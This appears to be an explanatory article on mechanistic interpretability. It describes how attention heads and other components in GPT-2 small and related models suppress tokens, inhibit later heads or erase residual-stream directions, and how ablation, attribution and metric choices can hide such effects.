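# Suppression and inhibition as computational mechanisms inside language models

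## What does it mean for part of a language model to suppress something?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a score to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To compute these scores, many small components each add a vector to a shared total, and a final step turns that total into one number per token. A component can lower a token's score as well as raise it, though explanations of how a model produces an answer tend to concentrate on the components that raise the right token's score. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, some components reliably lower the score of a token that earlier components had raised. Others reduce the activity of later components, or cancel a vector that an earlier layer had added.

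Researchers study these mechanisms as part of mechanistic interpretability, which uses a network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it runs. Suppression is a practical problem for this work. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) points out that a method that looks only for components that help with a task may miss the negative ones, which would make its account of the model unfaithful.

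### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, and much of the research on suppression describes them in the terms that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) laid out. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. At the start this vector holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the original token's vector plus everything that earlier layers wrote. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes the opposite.

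After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one direction for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). The further the stream points along a token's direction, the higher that token's raw score, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

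p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i.

Two sorts of component write to the stream. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has twelve in each of its twelve layers, carry information from one position to another. At position i, a head gives each position j up to and including i a weight A_ij and adds

Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

to the stream, where x_j is the residual stream at position j. The weights come from the head's QK circuit. It compares a "query" vector computed at position i with a "key" vector computed at each position j, and a softmax turns the resulting attention scores into weights. The matrix W_OV belongs to the OV circuit, which fixes what the head writes once it attends somewhere. The two do separate jobs, and Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights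 frozen. In a model built only of attention heads, the logits are now a linear function of the input tokens.

The other components that write to the residual stream are the neurons of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which work within a single position. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's values and passes it through a function that returns zero or close to zero for negative inputs. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the resulting activation and adds the product to the stream.

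So where can a minus sign come from? It cannot come from the attention weights, which are never negative and always sum to one. A head has no way of attending to a word by a negative amount. It can subtract through its OV matrix, which may turn the vector of an attended word into the opposite of the direction that would predict that word. Heads can also subtract from one another's attention: an earlier head changes a query or a key, a later head's attention score for some position drops, and the weight on that position shrinks while the other positions share what it lost. A neuron subtracts mainly through its output vector, since its activation in GPT-2 never falls below about −0.17. (Many newer models use gated neurons, whose activations can take either sign.)

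### Suppression, inhibition and erasure

Papers often use these words interchangeably. It pays to keep them apart, because an experiment that detects one can miss another completely.

Part of a language model suppresses an output token when it writes a vector that lowers the token's score. Given "All's fair in love and", early layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) attends back to the first "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next token, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They call any attention head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens a negative head.

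Inhibition means reducing the activation or the attention of a later component. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads change the queries of later heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John". An inhibiting head can act entirely through other heads, without itself writing anything for or against a name.

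Erasure means removing a direction that an earlier component wrote to the residual stream. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small four-layer model, where six heads in layer 2 write nearly the exact opposite of what one head in layer 0 wrote. They measured what share of the early head's output was still present at each depth, over 300 text samples. The share stayed near one until layer 2 and then dropped to around zero. The six heads together contributed a median of −0.90 times the original vector. To test causation, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what the OV circuits in layer 2 receive, changing nothing else. Each of the six heads then stopped erasing, so they were responding to the early head's output rather than writing a fixed vector that happened to oppose it.

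Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of such behaviour and offered a reason for it. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons that pass information through it, so clearing a direction makes room for other information.

The labels can overlap. When head 10.7 writes against "love", it also removes part of what earlier layers had written in favour of "love", so a head that suppresses may also erase. The label depends on whether the effect being discussed is on a token's score, a later component's activity, or the contents of the stream.

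### Features, and a precedent in vision

Researchers had described inhibition between units in image models before anyone described these attention heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and treated a negative weight from an earlier neuron to a later one as inhibition, because the later neuron becomes less likely to fire when the earlier one does. Neurons that detect curves receive positive weights from earlier detectors of similar orientation and negative weights from detectors of opposing orientation. In a larger circuit for dog heads, one pathway responds to heads facing left and a mirrored one to heads facing right. Over three layers, each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them before later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

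The neurons of InceptionV1 pass their input through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. After the ReLU, a strongly inhibited neuron looks the same as one that was on the verge of firing. *Zoom In*'s companion article *Curve Detectors* therefore looks at one neuron's values before the ReLU. They average about −200, and the neuron fires in 11% of cases.

Olah and colleagues also proposed that the meaningful unit inside a network is a feature, a direction in its activations that represents something describable, and that a single neuron only sometimes corresponds well to one feature. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now look for features with learned dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and approximates the model's activations at a given point as a weighted sum of a few of them. A transcoder uses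 the same approach to approximate an MLP block's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to diagram how features affect each other on a single prompt. The method holds the attention weights fixed, so the diagrams include the OV circuits but not the QK circuits.

"Feature suppression" is also the name of a fault in sparse autoencoders, unrelated to suppression inside the language model they are used to study. Many of these autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the size of their activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero, as intended, but it also shrinks the rest below the values that would best reconstruct the input.

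### Lowering one score raises the others

Suppose only three words can follow "All's fair in love and", and that some component subtracts 2 from the logit of "love".

| Token | Logit before | Probability before (rounded) | Logit after | Probability after (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3 | 71% | 1 | 24% |
| war | 2 | 26% | 2 | 67% |
| peace | 0 | 4% | 0 | 9% |

"War" goes from a distant second to a clear first, although its logit did not rise. The probability of "peace" grows by the same factor, about 2.6. A component that only pushes words down can therefore be an important part of how a model gets an answer right, and looking only at the logit of "war" will not reveal it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents a method for tracing a prediction back to the components behind it, and acknowledges that the method misses suppressive mechanisms because it stops at the logit.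 The probability of "war" does reflect the change, but it doesn't show what caused it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a word's log-probability can rise because its own logit rose or because its top rivals' logits fell, and that these probably involve different mechanisms.

If we instead leave "love" at 3 and add 2 to both "war" and "peace", the logits are 3, 4 and 2 rather than 1, 2 and 0. The probabilities are exactly the same, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting from one word's logit therefore has the same effect on the output as adding the same amount to all the others, so "this head suppresses *love*" always means that the head lowers "love" relative to other words.

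The usual remedy is to measure against the average token. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) recommended subtracting the mean contribution across all classes, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) centres the logits at each position on zero for the same reason. This can change the sign of a component's measured effect. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit of "love", 3 to "war" and nothing to "peace". Its average contribution is 1.33, so relative to that average it lowers "love" by 0.33. It raises "love" by 1 relative to "peace" alone and lowers it by 2 relative to "war" alone. Starting from the logits in the table, it would cut the probability of "love" from 71% to 27%. For most purposes, then, it suppresses "love", even though it adds to that word's logit.

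Researchers often avoid the constant by using the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when measures disagree, but it also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

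### How researchers measure a component's contribution

The direct effect of a component is what its output adds to the logits without passing through later components. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can estimate this effect by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix, after accounting for the normalisation step that rescales the stream just before the unembedding. This method, called direct logit attribution, gives a negative value for a token that a head suppresses, but it may not detect an inhibiting head at all.

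Erasure can make attribution misleading. Dao and colleagues built four prompts on which their layer-0 head got a sizeable direct score for the right answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". When they fed the head unrelated text instead, its score did not change, so it could hardly have been working out the answer. Most of its output was also gone after layer 2. The part of the cleaning heads' output that depended on this head had scores that correlated negatively with the head's own (−0.72). Attribution therefore made the head appear to support the right answer and the cleaning heads appear to oppose it, when their writes largely cancelled before reaching the output.

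The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, observing that GPT-2's intermediate predictions often come close to the final one well before the last layer. The lens is very useful for studying suppression because it can show that "love" was the top prediction before head 10.7 acted. It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, and in early layers its output is often nonsense. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) offers a corrected version, the Jacobian lens, which includes an averaged estimate of what the later layers would do. How much this correction helps seems to depend on the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6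 27B, while *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the logit lens better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. Much of the evidence on negative heads comes from GPT-2 small, so the logit lens remains a reasonable choice there.

Neither technique intervenes in the model. Ablation does: it replaces a component's output with something else and records what changes. The replacement can be

- zeros (zero ablation), which Wang and colleagues consider arbitrary, since later components may rely on the usual output as a constant offset;
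- the average output over some set of prompts (mean ablation), which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so that a head may still signal "a name comes next" without signalling which name;
- the output from a different prompt (resample ablation), usually repeated over many prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this averages the effects of many replacements, which is quite different from inserting one average vector.

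Some experiments add random noise to the input instead. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resample ablation, because zeros and noise can both push a model well outside its normal states.

The choice of replacement value can also reverse the sign of a head's measured effect. For example, a head might contribute −1 to the logit of "love" on one prompt and −3 on average over the reference prompts. Zero ablation raises the logit by 1, so the head looks like a suppressor. Mean ablation lowers it by 2, so the head looks like a supporter. Both results are correct, because zero ablation compares the head's contribution with no contribution, while mean ablation compares it with the head's average contribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution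 as choices that affect the outcome and that papers often leave implicit.

A poor metric can also cause a test to miss a negative head. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes two tests on the Mary-and-John task. Each runs the model on an altered prompt, restores one head's original output at a time, and measures the probability of the right name. In the first test, the altered prompt gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could not lower it by more than that, however strongly the head wrote against the name. This test missed one of the two negative heads that Wang and colleagues had found. The second test replaced the names in the prompt with three unrelated ones, which left the right name with almost no probability, and it detected neither head.

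## How does a model keep its attention off the wrong name?

The best-studied case of inhibition in a language model involves sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John's trip to the store, which breaks off after "John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Either name would be grammatical, so the right answer depends on ruling out the name that appears twice. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The right name's probability averaged 49%.

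The proposed explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components that accounts for most of its performance on a task. This circuit has 26 attention heads. Some of them detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this information and write it into the residual stream, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers copy the names they attend to into the prediction, and the changed queries make them attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

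### Tracing the signal backwards

Ablating an S-inhibition head would lower the logit difference, but it would not show which later components use the head's output. Wang and colleagues therefore devised path patching, which isolates the effect of one head on one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the logits or, for example, the query of a later head. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
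2. Run the original prompt again, giving one head its output from the altered prompt and holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record the value that the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with that value inserted at the receiver, and measure the change in the logit difference.

The researchers started from the logits and worked backwards. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, had large direct effects in favour of the right name and gave it an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's OV matrix to the vectors of many names and checked which tokens the result would predict. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover would therefore copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the answer depends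 on which name it attends to.

Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called the S-inhibition heads. From "to", they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Attention taken off "John" goes partly to "Mary", so no head has to write anything in favour of "Mary" at this stage.

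However, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", while the name movers have to avoid the first, so something must already have carried information about the first occurrence to the second. Another round of path patching found two kinds of head that do this. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads attend to the word just after the first. In repeated text, induction heads usually help to predict that the same word will follow again, but in this circuit their output points to the earlier name.

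### Position counts for more than the name

The S-inhibition heads might write something like "avoid *John*" or "avoid the second of the two names". To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on altered prompts. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the repeated name is still "John" but it now comes first, so the outputs carry the original name signal and a reversed position signal. The table gives the logit difference on the original prompts after each replacement.

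| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John". Reversing the name signal alone only halves its preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues approximated the six numbers with

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

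where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name. The average error was 7% of the baseline. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this two-signal account as a reference, and tests whether methods can find each signal among the four heads.

In the templates tested, the "position" signal is closer to "the name after *and*" than to a distance. Wang and colleagues had expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found three latents that mattered for the task, all of which seemed to respond to a repeated name that had earlier stood just before or just after the word "and". They then tested this without the autoencoder, by replacing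 the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. Changing the names and adding filler text at the start and between the two mentions, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

### The same heads on a different task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same kind of circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and asked whether the model uses it for anything else. In their second task, the model is given a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them. After one worked example, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it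 chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

The name and colour tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%. A task about comparing years shared only 3 of its 18 components with the name task, so two tasks do not always overlap this much. The colour task mainly lacked useful inhibition. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the listed colours and the answer to the worked example. Patching their outputs improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%.

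The researchers then forced the three inhibition heads to put half of their attention on each wrong colour. They did the same to a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours once the inhibition heads attended to those colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

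This intervention shows that the route from inhibition heads to mover heads isn't specific to names. It relies on knowing the answer, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could solve the task unaided. The model apparently fails because the inhibition heads receive a poor signal about what to inhibit. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question is about arrives too late, after the inhibition heads have acted.

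### A signal along a single line

In a follow-up, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the inhibition signal in the weights of GPT-2 small. Singular value decomposition splits a head's OV matrix into 64 pieces, each of which can write along only one direction:

W_OV = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Here u_i and v_i are unit vectors and s_i is the strength of piece i. For each piece, the researchers measured how strongly its output feeds into the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. In each S-inhibition head, one or two pieces dominated. The leading piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting the leading piece from a single head generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7 to 14%, but deleting it from head 7.3 made little difference.

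They also replaced a head's whole output with a fixed vector along its leading direction, and varied the vector's length and sign. For head 8.10, one sign moved the name mover's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and the opposite sign moved it away from the second. The vector came from the weights and contained no information about the particular names, so this part of the signal encodes only position.

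Such interventions can mislead, because a change along one direction may affect the output in a way the model does not normally use. To check for this, the researchers swapped only these components between pairs of nearly identical sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the average logit difference but changed the preferred name in only 35% of cases. This suggests that these directions play a major role in the choice of name but do not fully control it.

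The same directions matter for longer lists. In another test, a prompt names several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing object. The researchers moved the inhibition signal to a point in a three-dimensional space, again using the position of the right answer to choose the point. This raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The regions of the space that select different objects shrink as the list grows and begin to break up at around nine or ten objects. Merullo and colleagues think this crowding helps explain why the model performs poorly on long lists.

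### Larger models and other families

The findings about individual heads only partly hold in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for names with the ten most important for colours. Five matched in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads still copied words from the prompt. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, reached a similar conclusion for Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints published from throughout training. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the overall algorithm for the name task tended to stay the same while the heads that carried it out changed.

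Pythia also seems to rely more directly on suppression. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) searched three Pythia models for the head whose ablation most weakened the preference for the right name. In each model, this head attends from the final word to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. Ablating it reduced the logit difference by 2.66 in the 160-million-parameter model, about 70% of the total, and by 1.76 and 1.59 in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models. A head like this can lower the score of "John" without changing where any name mover attends, though the experiment doesn't rule out that it also changes their attention.

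Dahiya and Blondin ran a coarser test on Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, replacing the residual stream at the second "John" with values from a prompt in which no name repeats. The logit difference fell by about 4 in both models, so larger models evidently depend on information at that position too. It is unclear whether they use it to redirect attention or to lower a score, and Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that all these models share one circuit.

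### What the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating every head outside it, which preserved 87% of the logit difference. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. These matched well for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which they diverged by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original effect. This is partly because backup heads take over in the full model when the name movers are missing. The circuit also leaves the MLP blocks largely unexplained, which the researchers kept running throughout. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* adds that Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, and that such choices strongly affect the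 score.

Another test repeated both names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead. This fits the account that the model identifies the wrong name by detecting repetition. But the isolated circuit processes such prompts differently from the full model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced the discrepancy to a few heads, from duplicate token head 3.0 through S-inhibition head 8.6. These heads hardly distinguish the two repeated names in the full model, but they do in the isolated circuit, and this steers the name movers away from the wrong name.

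The isolated circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 884 sentences out of 100,000 that GPT-2 small got wrong. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15% of those it got wrong. Since there are two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 85%. Restoring omitted heads at 63 chosen combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% in a new test set, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points.

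Most of the recovered errors passed through the S-inhibition heads. When Zhang and colleagues inserted only the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The object in the sentence often contributed to these errors. When the researchers gave the restored heads that read the object the input they would have received if it had been a "snack" rather than, say, a "bone", the right name returned in 107 of the 137 cases. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues described therefore seems to be real, but things outside their circuit also influence it, and some of them lead the model to the wrong name.

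### Two heads that write against the answer

When Wang and colleagues first looked for heads with large direct effects on the logits, they found two, 10.7 and 11.10, that did not fit the algorithm. Their effects had the opposite sign to those of the name movers, and patching either head raised the logit difference. Both attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. In GPT-2 small, that name is "Mary", the right answer, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that lowering its score might help the model to hedge. The negative name mover in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name instead, so it helps on this task.

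## How do attention heads lower the score of a word that was about to be copied?

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small lower the score of the right answer on the name task, but few of the web pages in the model's training data resemble that task. McDougall and colleagues therefore studied head 10.7 (also written L10H7) on OpenWebText, a public recreation of that data. There the head mostly performs copy suppression, which means it lowers the score of a word that appears earlier in the text and that earlier layers are now predicting again. Head 11.10 does the same to a lesser extent. On average, this improves the model's predictions.

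### From "love" to "war"

At the last word of "All's fair in love and", copy suppression takes three steps.

1. Earlier layers predict "love". They copy it from the context, writing a vector along the unembedding direction of "love" into the residual stream at "and".
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that residual stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
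3. The head's OV circuit turns what it reads at "love" into a vector that points away from the "love" direction. Adding this vector lowers the logit of "love", and "war" becomes more likely.

The head is more selective than a rule that penalises every repeated word. The head attends strongly to a word only if the word is already in the text and earlier layers are predicting it.

To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues ablated the head and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if a word from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions at the head's input, was one of the two words the head attended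 to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions. In one, the text so far ended with "stopped cocaine and". The head lowered the logit of "cocaine", and the next word was "alcohol".

Most of the benefit of head 10.7 comes from its direct effect on the logits. Ablating only this direct effect raised the average loss by 0.0102, while ablating only the head's influence on later components raised it by 0.0016. Up to half of the smaller effect passes through head 11.10, which has less to suppress once head 10.7 has lowered a word's score.

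### What the weights show

Examples from text show what the head does on particular words. Its weights allow a test on every token in the vocabulary, provided that the inputs are simple enough. McDougall and colleagues first supposed that the head attends to a single position, and that this position contains information about only one token. The head's effect on the logits is then a column of the matrix

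W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP block, and W_U is the unembedding. The full matrix is 50,257 by 50,257. The column for "love" lists what the head would add to every token's logit if it attended to "love", and the diagonal entry in that column is the effect on "love" itself. In a head that copies words, the diagonal entries tend to be high. In head 10.7, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%.

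The formula includes the first MLP block because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens mainly from that block's output. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream right after the block even lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their", which the head hardly suppresses. The results were a little weaker on real text than in the analysis of the weights. When the head gave a word more than 10% of its attention, that word was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases. In 42% of cases, the attended word was among the ten but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one. For example, the head attended to "prisons" and lowered "prison", or attended to "keley" (the second half of "Berkeley" when no space precedes it) and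 lowered the full name. Related words have similar vectors, which explains part of this but apparently not all of it. McDougall and colleagues suspect that the head suppresses a word and all those closely related to it.

The second test asks where the head attends. Suppose that the residual stream at the current position contains nothing except the unembedding direction of one token, as if the model were predicting that token and had no other information. The attention scores are then a row of the matrix

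W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

The row for "love" shows how strongly a prediction of "love" would draw the head's attention to each token that could appear in the context. For 95.72% of tokens, the diagonal entry is the largest of the 50,257 in its row, which means that predicting a token would draw the head's attention most strongly to that same token.

A head that simply attended to earlier copies of the current word might also pass this test. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector for predicting "love" resembles the vector for having just read "love". As a control, the researchers replaced W_U with MLP₀(W_E), so the query represented the current word instead of the predicted one. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower. In a version of the test that included the head's bias terms, their median rank fell from first to below sixtieth. Head 3.0, one of the duplicate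 token heads from the name task, shows the opposite pattern, with a median rank of about second when the query represents the current word and about 1,900th when it represents a predicted one.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

The two weight tests show that the head could carry out copy suppression, but not how much of its behaviour on real text is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues measured this with an ablation that removes everything else the head does. The ablation has two parts, which can also be run separately.

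The OV part limits what the head can write. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to. The researchers kept only the component of each vector along the unembedding direction of the word at that position, and only if that component was negative. After this change, the head can only lower the scores of the words it attends to.

The QK part of the ablation limits which positions contribute to the head's output. The researchers used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model was predicting each context word just before the head acted. They kept the vectors from the 5% of positions whose words had the highest predicted probability and replaced the rest with averages. On "All's fair in love and", the full ablation keeps little more than the part of the head's output that lowers the score of "love".

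They scored the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the intact model gives token i the probability p_i and the altered model gives it q_i, then

D = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

which is zero when the two agree exactly. Averaged over OpenWebText, the score is

share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(whole head mean-ablated)

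If mean-ablating the head's direct effect shifted the predictions by 0.10 on average, and keeping only copy suppression shifted them by 0.025, the score would be 75%.

| Restriction on head 10.7 | Share of its effect explained |
|---|---|
| It can only lower words it attends to (OV part) | 81.1% |
| It can only use strongly predicted words (QK part) | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The explanation works best on the predictions that the head affects most. In the 1% of predictions that changed most when the researchers mean-ablated the head, the full ablation preserved 88.1% of the head's effect.

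### How much the percentages establish

The 76.9% figure is a share of the average change in the model's predictions, and it covers only the head's direct effect. It is not the share of words on which the head performs copy suppression, or the share of the head's benefit that copy suppression explains.

Zero is the wrong baseline for head 10.7's score, because many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% under the same ablation, although none scored as high. Part of the score therefore reflects how lenient the test is. The QK part is especially lenient because it leaves the attention weights at the retained positions unchanged. The result of 95.2% shows that nearly all of the head's effect comes from words the model was already predicting fairly strongly, but it does not show that those predictions drew the head's attention.

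The result also depends on the metric. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in very unlikely tokens, but such a change can greatly affect the loss if the unlikely token turns out to be the right one. When McDougall and colleagues used the loss instead, copy suppression explained 82% of the head's net effect but only 45% of the average absolute change. The two numbers differ because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Many of these changes cancel in the net figure, while the absolute figure counts them all, including the many cases where the head is of little use.

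A stricter experiment tested whether predictions control the head's attention. The researchers recomputed its attention to each context word using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that word's unembedding direction. Only 25% of the head's effect survived, although nearly all of it should have if the head responded to nothing else. The figure rose to 61% when the researchers also counted related words and fitted a scale and an offset for each token. Both figures should be compared with the 95.2% from the QK part, because neither version restricted what the head could write.

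Something else in the residual stream must therefore help direct the head's attention, and McDougall and colleagues do not know what it is. It probably serves the same function as the prediction, because the two tend to matter on the same words. On the name task, both signals come from the same name mover heads, and the unidentified signal contributes slightly more to the head's preference for "Mary" over "John". In the remaining failures, the head was often attending to a capitalised word, so proper nouns may have some extra property that draws the head's attention.

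The weight tests could not have revealed this, because their idealised inputs contain only a prediction. The real keys are also more complicated than the idealised ones. On the predictions where head 10.7 helps most, replacing the real keys of the most attended words with idealised ones reduced the attention on those words by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The account explains fairly well which word the head lowers when it acts, but it does not predict when the head will act or how strongly.

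### Why the head seemed to work against the model

Copy suppression offers a simple explanation for the negative name movers. The name movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" is in the sentence, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to it and lower its score, just as they would with "love", even though copying is correct here. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing the name movers' input to the two heads with outputs from prompts with unrelated names. Normally, both heads attend to "Mary" much more than to the first "John". After the change, the difference in attention weight was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Because the two heads respond to earlier predictions, they also suppress "Mary" less when a researcher ablates the name movers, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

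The same explanation covers anti-induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 and which behave like the reverse of induction heads. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, an anti-induction head attends to "Obama", as an induction head would, but lowers its score as the next word. The standard test for these heads uses a repeated random sequence of tokens. The right answer is always to copy, so a head that opposes copying always lowers the score of the correct token.

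McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on how much they lowered the right name in the name task and the right token in a repeated random sequence. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first on each. A random sequence has no names or grammar, so a mechanism specific to the name task could not explain this. But when the researchers measured copy suppression on ordinary text instead, they found some heads that did only one of the two.

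The head looks harmful in both tasks because their designers chose cases in which copying is correct. In ordinary text, a word that has just appeared is often a plausible but wrong guess, and the head helps by lowering its score. The benefit is about 0.3% of the model's total loss, which is small overall but large for a single head. This does not establish that training produces such heads because of that benefit.

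### When the text contradicts a fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested what models do when the word to be copied is false, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small could copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from training. Across 10,000 such prompts, it ranked the false word above the true one 96% of the time.

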